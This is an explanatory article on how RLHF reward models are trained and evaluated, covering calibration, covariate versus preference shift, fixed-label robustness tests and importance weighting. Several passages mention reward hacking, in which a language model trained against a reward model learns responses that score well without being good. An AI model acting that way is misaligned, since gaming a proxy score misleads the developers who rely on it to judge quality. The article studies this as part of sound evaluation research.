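# Covariate shift and preference shift in the evaluation of learned reward models

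## How reward models are trained and what can change afterwards

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. Developers train it on people's comparisons so that the responses people prefer get higher scores, and then use the scores to train or steer a language model. The scores substitute for human judgment when there are so many responses that asking people would be too expensive. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI version, which later papers treat as standard.

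The raw material is comparisons. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors saw a prompt with between four and nine responses from a language model and ranked them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields a lot of data; the dataset covered 33,000 training prompts. Each comparison has three parts: the prompt x, the pair of responses v, and the label s, which records the response that the rater preferred. (The rater can also be an AI system.)

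*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two responses from a public dataset. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Raters disagreed about which was better.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course on RLHF, derives it as follows. Give each response a positive strength, p1 and p2, and let the chance that a judge picks the first be its share of the total, p1 / (p1 + p2). Now write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^r1 gives

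P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2)) = sigmoid(r1 − r2).

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. If the long necklace answer scores 2 and the short one scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters will pick the long one. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. That difference equals the logarithm of the predicted odds that a rater picks the long answer.

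Training then needs a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad. For one comparison it is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected).

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the long answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the short one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

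Suppose raters disagree, with a share q preferring the long answer, and the model predicts that preference with probability p. The average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore pushes the prediction toward the probability that these raters prefer one response to the other, whether or not they are right. That probability, P(s | x, v), is the labeling rule, which the reward model estimates.

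The estimate is limited by the Bradley-Terry formula's assumption that odds multiply. If raters favor A over B by three to one and B over C by three to one, the formula implies that they favor A over C by nine to one, but real raters may not. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert notes that preferences over complex material can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Developers use a trained reward model's scores in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also trains the language model on these top-scoring responses. Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from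 the original model, because this training otherwise produces responses that score well without being good.

### Accuracy and calibration

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models, calls this measure "win rate".

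The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is harder to determine, because raters disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their training raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. At that rate of agreement, the best possible accuracy against a single rater's label is between 73% and 84%. It is about 73% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 84% if every pair divides them in the same ratio. The team's reward models, at 72.4%, were therefore closer to the limit than they would seem if 100% were possible. When the team trained on four groups of raters and tested on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%.

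Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the prediction for the necklace pair from 73% to 99.995%. Calibration measures how well the predicted probabilities match raters' choices. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it predicts an 80% chance that raters will choose a response, they choose it about 80% of the time. The standard summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average prediction and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size.

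Accuracy and calibration often improve together. On the public benchmark RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 69.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 26.7% for a baseline model, compared with 90.9% and 5.2% for its best model. Calibration also helps users decide when to get a second judgment. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3%, and a rise in accuracy to 87% after excluding about half the pairs, those with the smallest score gaps.

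*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of raters who prefer a response as the calibration target. Many training sets keep only the majority vote, which records a 55–45 split as a plain win for one side. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. The Bradley-Terry models they trained gave the winning response about as much probability on those pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when they trained on every individual label. A model can be overconfident in this way and still have high accuracy.

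### Three things that can change

The probability of seeing any particular comparison splits into three factors:

P(x, v, s) = P(x) · P(v | x) · P(s | x, v).

This factorization follows from a rule of probability, so it holds for every preference dataset. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use it to treat three factors separately: which prompts arrive, which responses get written to them, and the labeling rule.

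New prompts change the first factor. OpenAI's prompts were more than 96% English and came mostly from people trying out an early version of its product. A shop that uses the same reward model for a Portuguese-language gift adviser will send it very different questions, but raters' opinions of the two necklace answers will be the same as before.

A new response-writing model changes the second factor. The necklace question is the same, but the answers now include a comparison table and 900 words on alloys. Reinforcement learning also changes this factor, even if nobody installs a new model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that after training the language model may write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Jian and Yang hold this factor constant because the pairs in a stored dataset do not change. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the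 responses that a reward model scores in use can change.

The third factor changes when raters choose differently between the same two answers to the same prompt. New raters might read on their phones and want the 53-word answer, or the old raters might have grown tired of long answers. Lambert notes that preferences drift both during labeling and after it. Instructions can also change which answer raters choose. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For a request that could cause harm, the same person might well choose a different answer under each set of instructions.

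The labeling rule can change without anyone changing their mind if the mix of raters changes. Suppose 80% of desktop readers and 30% of phone readers prefer the long answer. It wins 55% of the time in an evenly mixed pool, but only 40% in a pool with four phone readers for every desktop reader, so the majority preference flips. Jian and Yang treat a change in the mix of groups as a separate level of shift. For a reward model with no information about who is rating, and with prompts and responses held fixed, this shift is a change in the third factor like any other.

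### Names for the changes

Statisticians had named most of these changes before reward models existed. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), with sample surveys whose respondents differ from the population as a typical case. The remedy was to weight each observation by how common its covariates (the input variables) are in the population relative to the sample. If the statistical model has the right form, the weights become unnecessary in large samples. All of this assumes that inputs and outcomes are related in the same way in the sample and the population, so reweighting old inputs does not correct for a changed labeling rule.

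In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terms. They found that published definitions of covariate shift contradict each other, and that one defines it as a change in the relation between input and label. They define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and in testing. For problems where the inputs determine the label, they call it covariate shift if P(input) changes while P(label | input) stays the same, and concept shift if P(label | input) changes while P(input) stays the same. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, use the same division and reserve "concept drift" for concept shift that depends on time.

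A comparison fits this scheme if we treat the prompt and the pair of responses together as the input. Covariate shift is then a change in one or both of the first two factors, and concept shift is a change in the third. Concept shift is called preference shift when the labels are preferences.

| Term | Prompts and responses | Labeling rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Change | Same | New questions, or longer answers |
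| Preference shift | Same | Changes | Same two necklace answers, different winner |
| Compound shift | Change | Changes | Train on one dataset, test on another |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues briefly discussed the compound case, in which both kinds of shift occur together. They wrote that it was rarer than the others and so hard that they considered it impossible to solve. It is routine with reward models, because the easiest way to test one is to run it on someone else's dataset.

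Recent papers often call that "preference shift" as well. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, use the term for training on one preference dataset, such as HelpSteer3, and testing on another, such as Anthropic's helpfulness data. They say the prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and dataset artifacts can all differ. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, motivate their "preference distribution shift" with users in different regions and cultures who want different things, which sounds like the third factor alone. But their method guards against any distribution within a set distance of the training data, measured over prompts, responses and labels jointly. Jian and Yang separate the levels but call them collectively "OOD preference shift" (out-of-distribution).

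The loose usage does no harm if the aim is a method that holds up under any change, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know why a reward model failed. For that purpose the narrow sense is better, in which preference shift is a change in P(s | x, v) for the same prompts and responses. A move between datasets then counts as a compound shift until someone shows that one of its components did not change.

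### Wanting something else, or misjudging

Even in the narrow sense, the labeling rule is about labels, and a label can differ from what is wanted because the rater made a mistake or because the rater wants something different from most people. Suppose the long necklace answer confidently and wrongly says that sterling silver never tarnishes. A rater who knows little about jewelry wants sound advice, as most people do, and picks that answer, but would switch on learning the truth. Another rater knows all about silver and picks the short answer because they dislike lists. The informed label is the one a rater would give with the relevant facts, skill and time. For the first rater, it differs from the label in the dataset.

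*Deep Reinforcement Learning*'s list of problems with preference data separates annotator mistakes, which it classes as label noise, from answers that suit one user but not another, which it classes as preference ambiguity. The book recommends fact-checking and expert labels for cases where raters prefer a fluent but wrong answer, but neither would address a preference such as a dislike of lists.

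More than 75% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. These figures probably understate how often raters misjudge responses, since a mistake that every rater makes produces no disagreement.

The rater may also have had no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue from decades of survey research that people answer questions on which they have no view, or form a view on the spot from whatever is salient. Raters may also interpret the question differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the paper's analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed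 the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. So some changes in a labeling rule will come from sampling a different set of unstable answers, rather than from changes in what raters want or in the mistakes they make.

The training loss does not reflect any of these distinctions. A reward model that reproduced the labeling rule perfectly would be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as the raters' disagreements allow, but it would still score the tarnish-proof silver too high.

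## Why a test with fixed labels cannot detect changed preferences

Developers usually check a reward model's robustness by changing its inputs. They translate the prompts, pad the responses or use responses from a newer language model, and then measure how often the reward model still gives the higher score to the response that the original raters preferred, or would have preferred. This is a fixed-label test, because the prompts and responses change while the labeling rule stays as it was in training. It can measure the effect of covariate shift, but its results carry no information about preference shift, however many pairs it includes.

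### Two worlds with the same test results

A hypothetical developer trained a reward model last year and will deploy it next year. Next year's raters might choose exactly as last year's did, or they might have lost patience with long answers and reverse the old verdict on a fifth of all pairs. In both cases, the same people labeled the same pairs last year, so training produced the same reward model. A fixed-label test scores that model against last year's labeling rule, so its results are also the same in both cases, including the accuracy on each topic.

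Suppose the developer builds an alarm for changed preferences from the training data and test results. Whatever formula the alarm uses, its inputs are the same in both worlds, so its output is the same too. Adding randomness doesn't help, because an alarm that goes off 5% of the time when nothing will change also goes off 5% of the time when a fifth of the labels will reverse. A larger test, or one in more languages, gives a better estimate of accuracy under the old rule but makes the two worlds no easier to tell apart. The developer may still have good reasons to expect stable preferences, but those reasons must come from outside the test.

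Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even a developer who has perfect knowledge of the old inputs and labels, and of how often each new input occurs, can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible labeling rule.

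Even when only two explanations for a shift remain, the new inputs may not be enough to tell them apart. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs from two classes form two overlapping bell curves, and the new data mixes the same curves in different proportions. Suppose the first class's curve made up 50% of the old mix and makes up 80% of the new one. If the labeling rule has not changed, an input midway between the curves still belongs to the first class half the time. If the first class has instead become more common, and its members look the same as before, that input belongs to it 80% of the time. The new inputs look identical in both cases, but every classifier's error rate differs between them.

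The same paper offers a method for estimating accuracy without new labels. It finds a confidence threshold such that the share of old examples below the threshold equals the model's error rate on them. The share of new examples below that threshold is then the predicted error rate. On image and language benchmarks, this was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. But if different raters judge the same prompts and responses, the reward model's confidence on each pair stays the same, and so does the estimate. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some kinds of shift.

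New labels solve the problem, and a few may be enough. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes a learner who knows that a point's label depends either on its horizontal position or on its vertical position, and that the same rule holds for old and new data. Both rules fit the old data perfectly but conflict on the new data, where the points are arranged so symmetrically that no number of old labels or unlabeled new points favors either rule. A few labeled new points are enough to decide between them. For a reward model with 80% accuracy, an estimate from 100 new labels would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop.

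### How far accuracy can move

Without new labels, arithmetic still limits what can happen. Let a be the model's accuracy on the old labels, and f the share of pairs on which the new label is the reverse of the old one. Let c be the share of pairs that the model got right and that the new raters reverse. Every pair then falls into one of four cells:

| | Label stays | Label reverses |
|---|---|---|
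| Model was right | a − c, still right | c, now wrong |
| Model was wrong | 1 − a − f + c, still wrong | f − c, now right |

Adding the two cells where the model is right under the new labels gives

new accuracy = (a − c) + (f − c) = a + f − 2c.

A fixed-label test measures a. It says nothing about f or c.

Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and raters reverse 20% of the labels. If the reversals are independent of the model's errors, c is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and the new accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.32 = 0.68. If the raters reverse only labels that the model had predicted correctly, c is 0.20 and accuracy falls to 0.60. That could happen if the model had learned a preference for long answers very well and the raters then lost that preference. If the raters reverse only labels that the model had predicted incorrectly, c is zero and accuracy rises to 1.00. A perfect score is implausible, but accuracy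 could plausibly improve somewhat, because new raters might know more about silver than the old ones and side with the model on pairs where the old labels were wrong.

In general c cannot exceed a or f, and it cannot be less than a + f − 1 or less than zero. Putting these limits into the formula gives

|a − f| ≤ new accuracy ≤ 1 − |1 − a − f|.

If a model has 80% accuracy on the old labels, its highest possible accuracy on the new labels stays at or above 80% until more than 40% of the labels reverse. Below 40%, knowing f, the fraction of labels that reverse, is not enough to tell whether accuracy will rise or fall. If the model has perfect accuracy on the old labels, its accuracy falls by exactly f.

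A change in preferences can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has 80% accuracy on the old labels and another has 75%. If 20% of the labels reverse, the first model's accuracy could fall to 60% and the second's could rise to 95%.

Assuming a limit on f narrows the range. If at most 5% of labels will reverse, the model with 80% accuracy will end up between 75% and 85%. A developer who needs at least 70% has to be confident that no more than 10% will reverse. The fixed-label test cannot provide that confidence, but it might come from earlier relabeling exercises, or from knowing that the task is something like arithmetic, where people's preferences about the answer are unlikely to change.

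Assuming that label reversals are independent of the model's errors is convenient for the middle of the range, but ordinary disagreement between raters already violates that assumption. At the rate of agreement among OpenAI's raters, a second label from the same pool would contradict the first about 27% of the time even with no change in preferences. A reward model's expected accuracy is the same against either label, since both are produced in the same way. So a + f − 2c must equal a, which makes c half of f, and noise reverses as many of the model's correct predictions as its mistakes. Assuming independence would instead have predicted a fall in accuracy from 72% to 60%. Because raters contradict one another even when preferences stay the same, a raw count of reversed labels overstates preference shift. It is more useful to compare the rate of reversal with how often the old raters would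 contradict one another.

Whichever response a model scores higher in a reversed pair, it is wrong under either the old label or the new one. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least f, so the higher one is at least f/2. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a related bound that requires only the overall frequency of each label. Suppose every pair lists the longer response first, and the longer response's win rate falls from 70% to 40% while the inputs stay the same. Then every model has an error rate of at least 15% either before or after the change. If the inputs change too, the bound shrinks by half the distance between the old and new input distributions, and it may reach zero.

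### Reweighting corrects for changed inputs only

Importance weighting, Shimodaira's remedy for covariate shift, gives each old comparison the weight Q(x, v) / P(x, v), where P is the old distribution and Q is the new one.

Suppose 10% of the training pairs include a comparison table, and in use 50% will. The reward model is 90% accurate on ordinary pairs and 60% accurate on pairs with tables, so its overall accuracy on the old data is 87%. Reweighting that data to match use gives pairs with tables a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.56. The weighted accuracy is 75%, which is what the developer will see in use if raters judge as before. Now suppose the new raters dislike tables and reverse every label on those pairs. Accuracy on them falls to 40% and overall accuracy in use to 65%, but the weighted estimate is still 75% because it uses the old labels.

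The algebra shows where the change in raters dropped out. The weight that would turn an average over old comparisons into an average over new ones is

Q(x, v, s) / P(x, v, s) = [Q(x, v) / P(x, v)] × [Q(s | x, v) / P(s | x, v)].

Importance weighting for covariate shift keeps the ratio of new to old pair probabilities and sets the ratio of new to old label probabilities, given the pair, to 1. Unlabeled new pairs are enough to estimate the first ratio, but estimating the second requires labels from the new raters.

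Even for changed inputs, the method needs old data that overlaps with the new. If the training set had no tables, there would be no table examples to weight. Liu and Ziebart (2017) state in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* that any input that can occur in the new data must have had some chance of occurring in the old. They also warn that a few very large weights can make the result depend on a handful of examples. If only 10 of 1,000 training pairs had tables, those 10 would have to supply half of the weighted average.

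Thin overlap between training and test inputs can greatly reduce a reward model's accuracy even when preferences stay the same. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) labeled pairs of responses with a fixed formula that gave one quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. They trained reward models on pairs in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on pairs like those in training and on pairs in which one quality tended to be high when the other was low. With a training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, accuracy was 67.8% on the first kind of pair and 59.7% on the second. The formula never changed, so the whole gap came from the inputs. A test with fixed labels is the right way to find this kind of weakness.

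*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weighting to correct for the shift in responses that reinforcement learning causes. The method weights each pair of responses from the original language model by the probability that the current model would write them, divided by the probability that the original model would. The full ratio also includes the raters' preference probability in both the numerator and the denominator, but this cancels because the method assumes it has not changed.

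Language models give every possible response a nonzero probability, so the overlap condition holds in theory. The weights were still so unstable that the team raised them to the power 0.001, which would turn a weight of a million into about 1.014. This stabilizes the estimate but leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

The method improved the smallest language model's summaries without new labels. After three rounds of training with corrected reward models, they beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. Besides reweighting, the method lets the language model drift further from its starting point, and in a single-run comparison that change accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

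One large reward model, in place of human raters, labeled the training pairs and judged the final summaries. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4.1 nano did both. Preferences could not change in either version, so the results support reweighting when the responses change but do not show whether it works when the raters change.

### Error bounds that cover both kinds of shift

A 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues treats covariate shift and concept shift (the general name for a changed labeling rule) in a single inequality. It has three terms: the error on the old data, the distance between the old and new inputs, and the average gap between the old and new labeling rules. The average runs over either the old inputs or the new ones, whichever gives the smaller gap.

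Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the third term breaks down when the inputs do not fully overlap. If no training pair contained a table, the old data does not determine any preference about tables, so the gap there could be anything. Their solution is to match old inputs with nearby new inputs, using a technique called optimal transport that finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other. They then compare the labels of the matched inputs. The resulting bound has the form

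new error ≤ old error + A × covariate shift + B × concept shift,

where A and B are constants that limit how quickly the loss can change as the input or the label changes. The covariate term needs only prompts and responses from the new setting. The concept term needs labels from there as well, because the estimator averages the distance between the labels of matched examples.

In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained on 60 families of enzymes predicted a temperature property for 120 others. The bound followed the actual errors closely, and Chen and Xia attribute the model's failures mainly to concept shift. They could do so because they had measured temperatures for the 120 new families.

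Preference labels would make the concept term harder to estimate, because the estimator compares individual labels rather than probabilities and so counts random disagreement as shift. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is small when inputs nearly determine labels, but in most preference data they don't. If raters agree 73% of the time, two batches of labels from the same people on the same pairs would show a concept shift of about 0.27, even though the true shift is zero. A developer could estimate that baseline by having the old raters label some pairs twice. Without any new labels, the developer would have to assume a value for the concept term, just as they would otherwise have to assume a limit on f.

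Testing on another dataset brings in new labels but also changes the inputs. Le and colleagues report that their harmlessness datasets differ in how often the preferred response is the longer one. Different raters or different responses could cause that. They conclude that they cannot attribute the lost accuracy to any single cause from their results. Separating the causes takes a two-by-two experiment that combines old and new inputs with old and new labeling rules.

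### If the rater were part of the input

Preference shift is arguably just covariate shift with a missing variable. Suppose group A prefers response 1 with probability 0.9, and group B prefers it with probability 0.2. When 70% of raters belong to group A, response 1 wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of the time. When only 30% do, it wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the time. As with the desktop and phone readers, the majority verdict flips though nobody changes their mind. But if the reward model also takes the rater's group as an input, the labeling rule stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes.

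The objection is correct. If the developer recorded each rater's group and knows the new mix of groups, importance weighting can estimate the new win rate from the existing labels. In this case, labels from group A get a weight of 0.3/0.7, those from group B get 0.7/0.3, and the weighted win rate of response 1 is 41%.

Standard reward models do not include the rater as a variable. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the usual formula assumes that all raters share one underlying set of preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when they don't, the model ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average win rate against the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but if all pairs are compared equally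 often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher score. The learned ranking therefore depends on the mix of raters, but that mix cannot be recovered from the scores.

Recording the rater is not always enough, however, because each kind of rater must also have judged answers to each kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. If only experts ask about rare diseases, the data cannot show what other users would want from an answer about them.

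They tested a similar case with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each simulated rater cared about one of the two qualities, and the reward models received that objective as an input. In training, helpfulness raters saw only ordinary requests and harmlessness raters saw only provocative ones. When these pairings were swapped, accuracy was just under 55%, hardly better than guessing, for all three model designs they tried. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the swapped pairings, and designs that kept the text and the objective apart improved it further.

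New raters are a harder case because a model that has learned one set of preferences per rater has none for someone it has never encountered. Developers can use characteristics such as age or profession instead, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models that do this. This works to the extent that new raters choose like old raters with the same characteristics. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that predicting a spread of scores for each response does not solve the problem either, because the spread does not show which judgments come from the same person. The model may predict that opinions are divided on both long answers and lists, but not whether the same people dislike both. Other models infer a new rater's preferences from a few examples, but those examples are new labels.

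The approach fails more completely when raters change their minds, because the name, group and profession in the record stay the same while the choice changes. Adding the date to the input would make the labeling rule constant again by definition. The change would then count as covariate shift, but it would be no easier to detect. The training data contains no comparisons from next year, so the overlap condition fails and there is nothing to reweight.

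The same difficulty arises with any unrecorded fact about the rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) models each label as depending on the rater's state at the time, so a dataset records an average over states. If the states vary independently around a stable preference, they act like extra noise. If most raters were tired when they labeled the training data and next year's raters are fresh, the average will shift, and nobody could detect this from rater ID numbers.

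Datasets often don't record what raters know, either. A rater who chose the long necklace answer because they believed that sterling silver never tarnishes may learn otherwise and now reject it, but nothing in the dataset would distinguish the rater's earlier state of knowledge from the later one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar knew every simulated rater's objective, and they leave open the case where objectives are hidden. They suggest drawing on what is known of raters' background and past behavior, or asking raters to explain their choices, which may no longer be possible for labels a developer has already collected.

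## The case for fixed-label tests

There are two good reasons to run a fixed-label test, even though it cannot detect changed preferences. First, training a language model against a reward model is certain to change its responses, because that is the purpose of the training, whereas raters' preferences may not change. Second, when the labeling rule is fixed, a drop in accuracy can only mean that the reward model misjudges the new text. When a test moves between datasets, as those of Le and colleagues do, a drop could have several explanations.

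### The shift that training guarantees

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes a training loop that developers often use. The current language model writes the responses used to train the next reward model, which then trains the next language model. The responses keep changing even if the prompts always come from the same distribution. If the developer doesn't update the reward model, its errors get worse as the language model changes, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) links the same drift to reward hacking, in which a language model finds responses that score well without being good.

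Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyze this problem with a single true reward that never changes. A reward model's error on a response is the difference between its score and the true reward. Two of the quantities they define are the mean squared error on the training data and the chi-squared divergence, χ², which measures how far the new prompts and responses have moved from the training data. A standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) connects them:

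average size of error on new data ≤ √(mean squared error on training data × (1 + χ²)).

For best-of-N sampling, a developer can calculate the last factor in advance, without predicting what future raters will want, if the same language model wrote the training responses. Choosing the best of N multiplies the probability of a response that outscores a share u of the model's responses by N·u^(N−1). Averaging the square of that ratio gives 1 + χ² = N²/(2N − 1), which is about 8.3 for N = 16. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error is 0.01, the average error on the selected responses could be as large as 0.29.

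Experiments confirm that covariate shift can do harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce performance under a gold-standard reward model. The gold-standard model was fixed, so changed preferences cannot explain the decline.

Training a language model changes the responses that its reward model has to score, but the reward model doesn't necessarily fail on them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI judge supplied the reward while a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to answer questions. An answer key that the judge never saw determined whether each of the 25,600 responses in a run was correct. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the language model's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so there was no sign of reward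 hacking. Responses grew longer without earning more reward. This is a fixed-label test of the shift that training causes, since the key labels each new response directly. Such a test works only for questions that have a key, and a longer run might have ended differently.

### Changing prompts and responses separately

An early controlled experiment came from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small public reward model and a dataset of English summaries that people had compared in pairs. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original labels. Averaged over the three languages, the results were:

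| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts. The two losses add up to 8.6 percentage points, close to the 7.9-point loss when both were translated. LeVine and colleagues note that the GENIES test suite, from concurrent work by Clymer and colleagues, only changes prompts and responses together. Such a test cannot measure the two effects separately.

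Calibration got worse when the responses changed but slightly better when only the prompts did. To test how the size of the shift matters, the team randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words at increasing rates. When they corrupted responses lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration became better than on intact text. This doesn't show that the model judged those responses well, since a model that predicts 50% for every pair and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. Moderate corruption is more worrying because it misleads the model but leaves it confident. The translations behaved like text with about 15% corruption, which is in this moderate range.

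A developer can sometimes notice this kind of shift without labels. LeVine and colleagues used a formula that flags a pair as unfamiliar when both responses score low, but it is too weak to detect the shift reliably. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated responses, it would pick out the translated pair 73% of the time. If the prompt were translated instead, it would do so 63% of the time.

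Prompts may have a small effect on accuracy because reward models partly ignore them, rather than because the models are robust. Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced every word of the prompt at random, accuracy fell less than they expected. A reward model that ignored prompts entirely would lose no accuracy in such a test. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this explanation. In the paper, a reward model ranked up to 32 candidate solutions to each of a set of math problems, and deleting the question disturbed the ranking less than the other changes to the input that the paper compares.

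*Poolwise* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish a reward model that is robust to rewording from one that ignores the prompt. It keeps each response unchanged and scores it under reworded versions of its own prompt and under other prompts, some chosen at random and some for their similarity or matching length. A good reward model should give about the same score when the prompt is reworded and a much lower one when it is replaced, because a good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another.

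Pairwise accuracy can also miss a prompt's effect on scores. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the same responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. Responses written for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" version. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" version, by 0.153.

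The average of the two gaps, 0.242, is the amount the "white" prompt adds to any response's score. It cancels when the model compares two responses to the same prompt, so it has no effect on pairwise accuracy or on training methods that compare responses within a prompt. Half the difference between the gaps, 0.089, is a bonus for matching the prompt's demographic. This bonus does not cancel, so training on it would teach a language model to tailor its answers to the user's group.

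### Rewording the responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench pairs using 28 kinds of alteration, none of which was supposed to change which response is better. The alterations included typos, paraphrases, stray quotation marks and, for code, a comment reading "bad" after every line of the preferred program. Accuracy fell across models of every size, sometimes to below chance.

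One alteration exposed a flaw in RewardBench itself. In all of its math pairs, the preferred solution puts its final answer in a box and the rejected one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A correct solution remains correct in either format, so changed preferences are not a plausible explanation for the drop.

After finding the cause, the team trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The alterations lowered this model's accuracy by 7.9 points on ordinary chat pairs, compared with 15.3 for standard training, and by 15.8 points on reasoning, compared with 20.7. The new model was slightly less accurate on the unaltered chat pairs (90.5% instead of 93.6%), but when the team used it to align a language model, the outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against those of a model aligned with the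 standard reward model. This is perhaps the best practical argument for fixed-label tests, because fixing a weakness found without new raters led to a better language model.

Rewording can also reveal differences between types of reward model. The reward models discussed so far, with their added scoring layer, are explicit. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The result can still serve as an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more probable it has become since training began. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types on the same 2,000 comparisons, starting from six language models. Average accuracy was:

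| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code pairs from other datasets | 62.1% | 72.0% |

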